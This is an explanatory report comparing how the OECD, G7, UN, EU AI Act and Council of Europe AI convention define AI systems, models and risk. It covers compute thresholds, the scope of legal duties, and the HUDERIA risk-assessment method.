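# How the OECD, G7, UN, EU and Council of Europe define risky AI

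## What a definition of AI decides

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) begin with a definition, because readers need to know what a rule covers before they can follow it. Five international bodies have written widely used texts of this kind: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market economies; the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies; the United Nations (UN); the European Union (EU); and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Their texts range from voluntary guidance to a law with heavy fines, and they differ in what they cover.

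Whether a product legally counts as AI can determine who has duties, which product those duties apply to and when they start.

### Who has duties, for what, and from when

A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an AI chat application, of producing obscene material. It did not hold the company behind the underlying language model responsible, because it found that the application's own components had drawn out the obscene content. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) discusses this dispute about responsibility alongside two disputes about the product.

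In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the authority had acted against the service, and the personal data may have remained in the model. Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, tried to benefit from a similar gap by arguing that its matching algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of numerical descriptions of faces. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues accept that differences in privacy law mainly explain that split, so the case is better evidence that a company can use a definition in its defence than that the definition affects the outcome.

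Definitions also determine when legal duties begin. Many duties in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, start with "placing on the market", which Article 3 defines as first making a system or model available in the EU. RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, points out that the Act's market terms already existed in EU product law, which also governs medical devices. The Act therefore treats AI much like a manufactured product, and its duties mostly do not yet apply to a company that is still experimenting in its laboratory.

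According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Act's duties for general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) began on 2 August 2025, but models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 therefore has two more years to comply than one that released a model the next day.

Lawmakers can also change a product's legal status when its software stays the same. The AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and a system can fall into that class because it is a "safety component" of a regulated product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because lawmakers thought the old definition of a safety component could cover too much. The test is now whether the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, intends it to prevent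 or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not qualify.

### A model, a system and a use

Suppose one company trains a large language model, a software firm builds a chatbot on it, and an employer uses the chatbot to rank job applicants. A text on AI can define the model, the chatbot or the ranking, and each choice focuses attention on a different organisation.

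The developer trains the model by feeding a computer program enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model is a very large set of numbers and a specification for calculating with them. Nobody can submit a job application to it yet, because it has no screen, text box or connection to the employer's files.

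The software firm supplies those missing parts, and the result is an AI system. The Act's preamble, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes models as essential components that become systems only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Sun and colleagues propose a more detailed division for current language models. On their account, the weights belong to the model, while the firm's standing instructions for the chatbot (the "system prompt") and any database the chatbot consults belong to the system. An applicant's CV belongs to neither, because it is only data passing through.

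The division matters when something goes wrong. If the chatbot ranks women below equally qualified men, the cause might be patterns the model learned from its training text, the software firm's instructions, or the employer's choice of criteria. A different organisation controls each of these, and an outsider looking at the ranking may be unable to tell which one caused the problem.

Lawmakers have given systems far more attention than models. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, along with the academic literature, and counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but 43 for models. The AI Act follows the same pattern, defining a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model in general, according to *Zooming in on AI* on the legal news site JD Supra.

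The employer's ranking of applicants is a use rather than an object, which makes it awkward to define. The AI Act defines uses mainly by their "intended purpose", the use that a provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If the software firm sells its chatbot as a recruitment tool, the intended purpose is clear. But if the firm sells a general assistant and the employer alone decides to rank people with it, lawmakers need another rule to establish whose intention counts.

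The Act calls the company that trained the model its provider, the software firm a "downstream provider", and the employer a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Importers, distributors and other intermediaries have separate roles. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main categories of actor in Article 3, whose obligations grow with a system's capabilities and depend on the setting in which it is used. One company can hold several roles at once, as a large developer does when it sells a chatbot based on its own model.

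The Act does not define AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The European Commission considers the existing terms sufficient because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface that makes it an AI system.

### Risky because of its use, or because of what it can do

When risk is defined by use, the regulator looks at what people do with a system and who could suffer from an error, because the same system can be used for tasks with very different stakes. For example, a chatbot could both suggest recipes and rank job applicants. A wrong ranking can keep someone from getting a job, which is much more serious than a spoiled dinner.

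Most of the AI Act works this way. The Commission describes four tiers: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems that need only transparency (a chatbot must tell people that it is not human), and everything else. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm, notes that an annex to the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. When the Commission proposed the law, officials estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into the last tier and face no requirements.

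However, a list of uses covers only those that someone has foreseen and written down, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Suppose the model in the example can also write software that breaks into computer networks. It has that ability whether the chatbot is recommending soup or sorting CVs, and the ability carries over to every other product built on the same model. Defining risk by capability addresses this problem by considering what a model can do before anyone has chosen a purpose for it.

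The two approaches can coexist. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (European Parliament's research service, 2025) summarises the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. So the employer's ranking tool could be high-risk even if the model inside it raises no special concern, and a harmless recipe assistant could run on a very powerful model.

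It is harder to establish what a model can do than what it is used for. An inspector can learn from an advertisement that software is meant for recruitment, but tests of a model's abilities cover only those that testers thought to look for. Regulators have therefore looked for a number that developers can calculate and that tends to rise with capability. The usual candidate is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

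The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Engineers often estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11), trained on 10 trillion tokens (10^13), would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. This figure is the total number of operations, not the number per second, so a slow cluster of chips running for a year can reach the same total as a fast one running for a month.

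Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check the estimate against the number of chips and the time they ran. But a developer with better data or methods can get a more capable model from the same amount of compute, and compute doesn't measure a model's safeguards or eventual uses. Under EU law, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can change the threshold.

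### Binding law and soft law

A definition of AI has different consequences in a statute than in a declaration. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, Nathalie Smuha writes that most official initiatives on AI have been ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules, which means authorities can punish a breach. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

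Lawyers call the non-binding texts soft law. No court will fine a company for ignoring an OECD recommendation, but soft law can still shape binding law. Sun and colleagues traced most of the definitions in regulations and technical standards, including the AI Act's definition of an AI system, to the OECD's work. This borrowing creates a difficulty because the OECD deliberately left legal responsibility out of its definition, and the EU then adopted similar wording in a law whose main purpose is to assign responsibility.

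The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, so it binds the states and organisations that ratify it, and they must then decide how to make companies comply. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Rotenberg, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2025). It had 21 signatures by its second anniversary in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The Dutch government's treaty database lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and no date of entry into force.

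| Body | Members | Main text | Date | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Mostly high-income market economies | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | 2019, since revised | No |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems | October 2023 | No, companies follow it voluntarily |
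| United Nations | 193 states | General Assembly resolutions 78/265 (civilian AI) and 79/239 (military AI) | March and December 2024 | No |
| European Union | 27 states | AI Act | June 2024, amended July 2026 | Yes, though some duties start only in 2027 and 2028 |
| Council of Europe | 46 states, including all 27 in the EU | Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Opened for signature September 2024 | Yes for those that ratify, once it enters into force |

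The employer in the example has time to prepare even under the binding law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, which include employment, start on 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

### Four questions for every text

Texts that differ this much are easier to compare by asking the same questions of each. One question is what object the text defines, which may be a model, a system or a use. Some texts name an object without defining it. Another question is what makes that object risky, which may be a listed use, a level of capability or a kind of harm, such as interference with human rights.

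Legislators can classify AI systems by writing a list, as they did in the EU, and give an executive body the power to update it. Providers still have much influence, because how they describe a product's intended purpose helps determine which rules apply. The Council of Europe's convention leaves much of the judgement to governments, which must scale their measures to the severity and probability of harm.

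A product can meet a definition of AI and still fall outside the rules. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence, so if an army used the chatbot that ranks job applicants to rank targets, the chatbot would still be an AI system in the convention's sense, but the convention would not apply. The convention also lets states leave out activities that protect their national security, within limits, and mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. The UN handles civilian and military AI in separate resolutions, and the General Assembly took up the military side only in 2024. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) notes in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that there is no universally agreed definition of AI, so the two tracks have none to share.

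## The OECD definition of an AI system

The closest thing to a shared definition of AI is in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. The Recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it commit politically to doing their best to follow it. At the end of 2023 it had 46 adherents, comprising the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore (OECD, 2024). The EU and the Council of Europe have drawn on the definition for their own texts.

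The drafters defined an "AI system" rather than AI itself because a system is more tangible and gives policymakers something to act on, according to *What is AI?*, an OECD post that summarises its official guidance on the definition.

### What changed in 2023

The OECD Council revised every part of the definition on 8 November 2023, six months before it revised the rest of the Recommendation. It wanted the definition to cover generative AI clearly and to align with rules then under discussion elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan.

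| Element | May 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "a machine-based system that can" | "a machine-based system that" |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input and inference | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
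| Effects | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Differences between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

Under the 2019 wording, a person set the system's objectives. This describes a chess program, whose developer writes the goal of winning into the code, much better than it describes a language model. In a post on the update, the OECD points out that nobody explicitly programs the objectives of a model like ChatGPT. The model acquires them partly by imitating text that people wrote and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of the model's answers.

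The OECD's explanatory memorandum, published in March 2024 after the revision, describes several ways for a system to have an objective (OECD, 2024). A developer can encode it directly. It can be implicit in rules, as when a driving program is instructed to stop at red lights but not explicitly to avoid accidents. It can also be implicit in training data, in which case the engineers may not know what it is. Some systems learn more about their objectives as they run, such as a recommender that gradually infers a user's tastes.

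The definition no longer describes objectives as "human-defined", but according to the memorandum, they can always be traced back to a human who started the system's development. This holds even though some systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. The change therefore concerns how a system gets its objectives and does not affect who is responsible for the result.

The most important addition is "infers". Engineers normally use the word to describe a finished system turning an input into an output. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixels of a photograph and produces a label such as "dog". The memorandum also applies the word to the building of the system, when developers derive a model from data, so the definition covers that stage too.

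The OECD added "content" to the outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. It regards text, images and video as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, so in its view the 2019 wording already covered generative AI. The OECD also changed "real" to "physical" for clarity, reasoning that virtual environments are real too, since a system can act on them and receive information back.

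A system's autonomy is the degree to which it can learn or act by itself once people have delegated a task to it. Adaptiveness means that a system can keep changing after release, as speech recognition software does when it adjusts to its owner's voice. The definition sets no minimum for either, so a language model whose weights never change after release still qualifies as an AI system.

Adaptiveness matters to regulators because the results of a safety check at launch may no longer hold once the system has changed. The memorandum explains that a regulator would need assurances about every future version of the system, whatever data it learns from. Automatic testing during each round of adaptation would help somewhat.

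The Recommendation does not define a model separately. The memorandum describes a model as a core component of a system, and the Recommendation lists models among the resources that make up "AI knowledge". It also treats building or adapting a model as a phase in a system's life, so a company that only trains models is still an "AI actor" with responsibilities under the text. But the definition does not distinguish a model with one narrow skill from one that can do almost any office task.

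### An assistant and a payroll program

Suppose a company runs two programs. One is an assistant, built on a language model, that drafts emails and answers questions from staff. The other is a payroll program with fixed rules. It multiplies hours by an hourly rate and subtracts 25% for tax, so an employee who works 160 hours at €20 earns €3,200 and receives €2,400.

The two programs share several elements of the OECD definition. Both are machine-based and have objectives, which are implicit in the assistant's training data and in the payroll program's rules. The assistant receives questions as input, and the payroll program receives timesheets. The assistant's emails influence the people who read them, and the payroll program moves money between bank accounts. The payroll program may be more autonomous, because it can pay everyone at the end of the month without anyone pressing a button,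 while the assistant waits for a question.

The remaining element of the definition is inference. A programmer decided in advance exactly how the payroll program gets from hours to pay. Nobody wrote out how to get from a question to a good answer, so the assistant's developers had to derive a method from large amounts of text. On this reading, the assistant infers how to generate its outputs, while the payroll program only follows instructions and so falls outside the definition.

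The OECD also counts systems whose rules people wrote by hand, which it calls symbolic or knowledge-based AI. One of its examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, but its good moves came largely from reasoning about how a game might continue. A payroll program does nothing comparable, so it is sensible to leave it out. But if a company keeps adding rules for overtime, sick leave and foreign tax, it is hard to say when the program has gone from doing arithmetic to reasoning.

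The OECD accepts this difficulty and describes a continuum with no clear line between AI and other software. Its example is optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text. Most people no longer think of it as AI, although it uses textbook AI methods.

If the company's payroll program had an added component that learned from past records to flag suspicious overtime claims, the program would clearly contain an AI system, even if the pay calculation stayed the same.

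### Breadth, and the missing test of risk

The OECD says its definition of an AI system is deliberately inclusive. It covers both spam filters and the most capable language models in the world, so it gives regulators little help in deciding which systems deserve attention. Anyone who applies it in a specific context may need extra criteria to narrow it, and governments may add rules for certain types of system. For instance, decisions about public benefits may raise more concern than other uses of the same technique.

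This is a good answer for the Recommendation, which imposes no penalties and asks people to act according to their role and context. It is less helpful to a legislature that copies the definition into a statute, because the legislature then has to supply the narrowing criteria. Narrowing by purpose also does not resolve the borderline cases. A law limited to "AI systems that determine pay" would cover far fewer products than the OECD definition, but a company would still need to know whether its payroll program was an AI system.

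The definition also contains no test of risk. An assistant that suggests films is an AI system even if its mistakes do little harm, while a payroll program may fall outside the definition even though a fault in it could leave thousands of people unable to pay their rent. The OECD notes that simple AI systems can still carry risk, although it may be easier to show that they are safe.

### Where the OECD deals with risk

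The OECD published its most detailed classification of AI systems before the new definition. The *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022) sets out 37 criteria under five headings: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. The criteria include whether people can opt out of the system, whether it could affect human rights, whether its failure would disrupt essential services, and how much it does without human involvement.

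Two of the worked examples show that a system's autonomy is a poor guide to its danger. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go better than any human professional, has high autonomy but no effect on human rights or essential services. A credit-scoring system has low autonomy because it only recommends a score, but people cannot opt out of it, and it can affect their right to equal treatment and their access to a loan.

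The framework does not turn the answers into a score or a category such as "high risk". The OECD planned to develop a weighted risk-assessment tool later. Health authorities in the UK have adapted the framework to help decide how to assess medical technologies, and the US standards agency NIST uses it in its guidance on managing AI risk.

The OECD tested a draft of the framework in a public survey in 2021 and received 151 complete responses. Respondents agreed more about specific applications, such as credit scoring, than about general ones, such as voice assistants. They also struggled with technical questions. When they had to choose one of three levels for a system's autonomy, on average only 56% gave the same answer. The OECD concluded that the framework works best for specific applications. This is a serious limitation now that one general-purpose model can support thousands of applications.

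Another approach is to define the harm and work back to the system. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and laws. On their definition, an AI incident occurs when someone's development or use of an AI system, or a malfunction in it, leads directly or indirectly to harm. They recognise four kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health, including their mental health;
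- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, and near misses count as hazards. An incident is serious if, for example, it causes a death or a serious and irreversible disruption to infrastructure. A serious incident becomes an AI disaster when it disrupts a community or society so badly that the people affected may be unable to cope using their own resources.

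If the company's assistant ranks female job applicants below equally qualified men and the company follows the ranking, that is an incident because it violates the women's rights. If a tester notices the bias before anyone uses the ranking, the bias is a hazard. But if the payroll program fails and nobody receives a salary, the harm is an AI incident only if the program counts as an AI system, so borderline cases under the OECD's definition also make its count of incidents uncertain.

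These terms cover more than a list of sensitive uses would, including deliberate misuse and harm during development, such as training a model in a way that infringes copyright. A regulator can also treat a dangerous capability as a hazard before anyone has exploited it. But "plausibly" is a loose standard with no probability attached, and Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious. Two countries could therefore use the same definitions and report very different numbers of serious incidents.

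The EU drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system, while the OECD's definition of a serious incident largely follows the draft of the EU's AI Act.

The Recommendation addresses risk most directly in its AI Principles, five for everyone involved with AI and five for governments. The OECD revised them in May 2024. The safety principle now calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing "undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD also added that developers and users should address risks from misuse and from uses outside a system's intended purpose. That would cover an employer who ranks job applicants with an assistant sold for drafting emails.

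Under the OECD's accountability principle, organisations should manage risk throughout a system's life, from design to retirement. The OECD lists harmful bias and threats to safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property among the risks to manage. It does not rank systems by risk. How much an organisation must do depends on its role, the context and its ability to act.

None of these texts sets a threshold for capability or training compute. The OECD's main contribution on the most advanced systems is running the scheme through which companies report how they follow the G7 code (OECD, 2025).

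### AI agents and the 2026 papers

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published by the OECD in February 2026, compares how 18 sources describe agents and matches the descriptions to the parts of the OECD's existing definition of an AI system. It does not write a new legal definition. All 18 sources mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data or input, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land.

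The paper distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", terms that companies often use interchangeably. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD post on the findings, defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several agents working together, dividing up tasks and pursuing complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision.

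The paper also distinguishes autonomy, the ability to act without human help, from agency, the ability to form goals and plan ahead. A thermostat and the payroll program have autonomy but not agency. As PPC Land reports, the paper grades autonomy in four levels. At the lowest level, a system only makes recommendations. At the second it acts if a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. A legislature could use this scale to narrow the OECD definition, for example by placing duties only on systems that act without prior approval.

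Some critics want a separate definition of agentic AI. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys definitions from international bodies, regulators and companies, including the OECD's, and finds technical inaccuracies in all of them. It proposes a definition based on the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. This definition emphasises planning and multi-step action through tools and other agents.

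The OECD definition covers AI agents, although it mentions neither planning nor tools. An agent that books business trips has an objective, infers from its input how to meet that objective, and makes decisions that affect the world. The definition does not distinguish this agent from a spam filter, but that matters only to someone who wants to set separate duties for agents.

Other OECD work in 2026 has been more practical. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page lists guidance from February to help businesses manage AI risks. In the same month, the OECD published an analysis that sorts AI incidents and hazards reported in the media into 14 themes, according to NRAT, a Ukrainian repository of academic texts.

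The 2026 copy of the Recommendation still has the November 2023 definition. The committee responsible for the Recommendation must next report on the text's continued relevance by May 2029.

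## The Council of Europe convention and risks to human rights

The Council of Europe (2024) used in a treaty the OECD's definition of an AI system, which has no legal force of its own and no test of risk. The treaty, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with those three values. Because the definition is so broad, the treaty identifies AI of concern by the effects a system could have on people and institutions.

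### The borrowed definition

Article 2 of the convention refers to outputs that "may influence" physical or virtual environments, while the OECD text uses "can influence". "Can" suggests an ability and "may" a possibility, but it is hard to think of a system that would meet one test and fail the other. The other changes are editorial: the treaty spells out "artificial intelligence", drops a comma and limits the definition to the purposes of the convention.

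The Explanatory Report, a commentary on each article, gives the drafters' reasons (Council of Europe, 2024). They praised the quality of the OECD experts' work, and they wanted governments to use the same terms so that a country could implement several international texts on AI without reconciling competing definitions in its own law.

The drafters contrast AI systems with simpler traditional software, which runs automatically on rules written only by people. This excludes a payroll program with fixed rules. Read literally, it would also exclude some of the more elaborate hand-written systems that the OECD counts as symbolic AI. But the drafters refer to the OECD's own memorandum for a fuller explanation, so the OECD's broader reading probably prevails. A party (a state or organisation that has ratified the treaty) can make the definition more precise in its own law, provided it doesn't narrow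 the treaty's scope.

The Explanatory Report does not bind courts, and it includes a notice that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still treats it as an important guide because the drafters negotiated it together with the treaty. There is also little else to consult, since the Council of Europe keeps the states' negotiating positions confidential.

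The convention defines only one term, "AI system". Early drafts also used the terms "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject", and gave the AI subject specific rights, such as human review. Negotiators had removed all three terms by July 2023.

The convention has no category for AI models, whether general-purpose or not, and no threshold for capability or training compute. It covers a model only as part of an AI system. The Explanatory Report lists building a model, or fine-tuning an existing one for a specific task, among the activities in a system's life cycle.

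### Risk as a possible effect

Article 3 covers any activity in an AI system's life cycle that has "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The life cycle runs from design to retirement and includes collecting data, testing, supplying the system and monitoring it in use. The drafters left the list of activities open because the activities may change with the technology.

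A chatbot that an employer uses to rank job applicants falls within the convention's scope because the ranking could discriminate against women, whether the underlying model is small or among the most capable. The same chatbot has little potential to interfere with anyone's rights when it suggests recipes.

The convention covers human rights that already exist in international and national law, and the drafters did not intend to add new ones. It also covers harms to democracy and the rule of law, which may have no identifiable victim. The Explanatory Report gives as examples disinformation that weakens public debate and AI that influences court rulings. A system that floods an election campaign with false news could therefore be in scope even if no voter could show that it had violated their rights. The preamble mentions health, the environment and employment, but only as wider risks that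 it encourages governments to consider.

Once an activity is in scope, Article 1 requires each party to take measures against the risk, scaled to the severity and probability of the harm. Each party decides how to weigh the competing interests. It can pass a new AI law or rely on its existing discrimination and data protection laws, and official guidance or court decisions can also count as measures. One country might require an independent audit of the ranking tool, while another might rely on its courts to hear discrimination claims.

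Some duties apply only at a higher level of risk. Article 14, on remedies, requires documentation of systems that could "significantly affect human rights". When such a system makes or substantially informs a decision, the people affected must be able to get enough information to contest it. If an employer rejected an applicant mainly because of a chatbot's ranking, she should be able to learn enough about the ranking to challenge it. But each party to the convention decides what "significantly" and "substantially" mean, so she might have a remedy in one country and not in another.

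Stoyanova finds the convention's vocabulary confusing because it switches between "risks", "adverse impacts" and the "potential to interfere". Stoyanova also argues that the lack of risk categories reflects the treaty's abstract style and does not necessarily weaken its obligations. This is a fair point about governments, which cannot escape their duties because a system is missing from a list. But a company cannot learn from the treaty whether its product is high-risk and has to look to national law.

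### Public bodies and private companies

The convention binds its parties, and companies have duties only through the measures those parties take. Article 3 divides these measures by who is using the AI.

Paragraph 1(a) covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. If a city council ranks applicants with the chatbot, the convention applies in full. It also applies if the council pays a recruitment agency to do it, because the Explanatory Report includes private firms under contract to a public authority. Stoyanova compares this with the general rules of international law, under which a state is responsible for those who exercise its powers or act on its instructions. The boundary is uncertain because countries disagree about which services are public. A private company that runs a prison clearly exercises public power, but a private school with some state funding is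 a harder case.

If a supermarket uses the same chatbot to hire cashiers, paragraph 1(b) applies. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from private actors, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must formally declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway chose to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but named none. The EU said it would apply the principles and obligations by implementing its AI Act, and added that other EU laws may contribute.

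Because of the EU's choice, most of the supermarket's duties depend on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The EU's declaration refers to companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. This is narrower than the convention, which covers an AI system's life cycle from design onward. But many of the Act's duties concern how the provider designed and tested a product before selling it, which reduces the difference.

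Stoyanova thinks the two options are hard to tell apart in practice, because a party that takes the first does not necessarily have to pass a law, and a party that takes the second still has to address the risks. According to the Explanatory Report, even voluntary measures can be enough. A government could therefore meet its obligation partly by encouraging companies to follow a code of conduct, which the supermarket could ignore even though the treaty binds the state.

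This freedom has some limits. A party cannot use its choice to weaken its existing human rights obligations. It must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public and private actors. It also cannot exclude the private sector through a reservation, a statement that a state does not accept part of a treaty. The convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, where national governments may lack power over matters that belong to their states or provinces.

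### Security, defence and research

The other paragraphs of Article 3 set out exclusions. Under paragraph 2, a party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. This exclusion depends on an activity's purpose, not on who carries it out, so it can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence service. Excluded activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions.

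The convention can cover some uses of a product and not others. If a government buys a facial recognition system, the convention applies when police use it to find a burglar, because the Explanatory Report keeps ordinary law enforcement in scope as long as national security is not at stake. The government does not have to apply the convention when its intelligence service uses the system to track a foreign spy. A government might be tempted to describe a protest movement as a threat to national security, and the convention sets up no court to review that description. Parties settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means. People under surveillance could still rely on other treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights.

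Paragraph 4 excludes national defence from the convention. Unlike the paragraph on national security, it sets no conditions and gives parties no choice. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. They also noted that other international law still applies to military AI.

Paragraph 3 exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A software firm that tests its ranking tool on invented CVs would be exempt. If it tested the tool on real applicants and an employer acted on the results, the exemption would not apply.

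The exemption also covers much less once the firm releases the tool. According to the Explanatory Report, the design and development of a released system should in principle comply with the convention too. The firm would therefore be unwise to ignore bias in its training data during the research phase. A system that stays in the laboratory and affects nobody outside it remains exempt, although parties to the convention must still exchange relevant information about risks that arise in research.

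### Managing risk under Article 16

Article 16 contains the convention's main rules on risk. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must, as appropriate:

- take account of the context and intended use of a system;
- take account of how severe and how probable its impacts are;
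- consider the views of people whose rights it may affect;
- apply repeatedly throughout its life cycle;
- include monitoring for risks and adverse impacts;
- include documentation of risks, impacts and the approach to managing them;
- require testing before first use and after significant changes.

The convention calls for testing and for considering the views of affected people only "where appropriate", a further qualification that gives governments considerable room to decide when either is necessary.

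"Intended use" resembles the AI Act's "intended purpose", but Article 16 of the convention treats it as one consideration among several, so a use that the provider never advertised can also count if the context makes it relevant.

The Explanatory Report adds duration and reversibility to severity and probability as factors in assessing risk. It describes two ways to organise the assessment. A legislature can sort systems into risk categories in advance, or the organisations responsible for a system can assess it themselves. Governments may combine the two, for instance by requiring detailed assessments only for certain categories. A country could therefore comply with the convention by listing high-risk uses, as the EU does, or without such a list.

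Paragraph 4 requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban, a moratorium (a temporary ban) or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not name any prohibited uses, so each party decides which uses are incompatible and what to do about them.

A government considering AI that is supposed to detect lies from the faces of asylum seekers would have to assess whether using it was compatible with their rights. If not, the government could ban the software, suspend its use until better evidence was available, or restrict it in some other way. The drafters regard bans and moratoria as suitable only for unacceptable risks, and suggest first examining whether other measures could reduce the risk. They also want governments to review bans and lift them if the risks fall enough. Two governments could examine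 the same software in good faith and reach opposite conclusions without breaching Article 16.

### How HUDERIA grades risk

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers governments and companies a more detailed procedure for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It began with a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and a first set of supporting materials a year later. HUDERIA is voluntary, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the convention.

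The first stage is a context-based risk analysis. A team describes the system and examines where the organisation will apply it, how developers built it and how staff will use it, looking for conditions that make harm more likely. For the ranking tool, these conditions might include a history of discrimination in the industry, training data with few women in senior jobs, and managers with no training in questioning the ranking.

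The team then examines each possible harm using four variables. Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity, and the fourth variable is probability. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope covers how many people it affects, how long it lasts, and whether some groups are more exposed than others. Reversibility is how far those people could return to their earlier situation.

The ranking tool could deny applicants a fair chance at a job, which is a serious harm. Its scope depends on how many employers use the tool, and it might fall mostly on women. The harm is fairly easy to reverse if someone finds the bias before the interviews, because the employer can rank the applicants again. It is much harder to reverse once the employer has hired someone else. The team could estimate the probability of harm by giving the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex.

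HUDERIA does not prescribe how to combine the four variables, and the choice of method can change which system ranks first. Suppose two teams score the same two systems from 1 to 5 on scale and scope, leaving the other variables aside. One system could cause the wrongful detention of a few people, so it scores 5 for scale and 1 for scope. The other could delay benefit payments to several thousand people, and it scores 3 for both. A team that multiplies the scores ranks the benefits system first, by 9 to 5. A team that uses each system's higher score ranks the detention system first, by 5 to 3.

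The guidance reduces this problem but does not remove it. It suggests that for human rights, a method should include both grave harms to a few people and lesser harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it points to wide and long-lasting effects. This makes sense because one false news story seldom changes an election, but a constant supply might.

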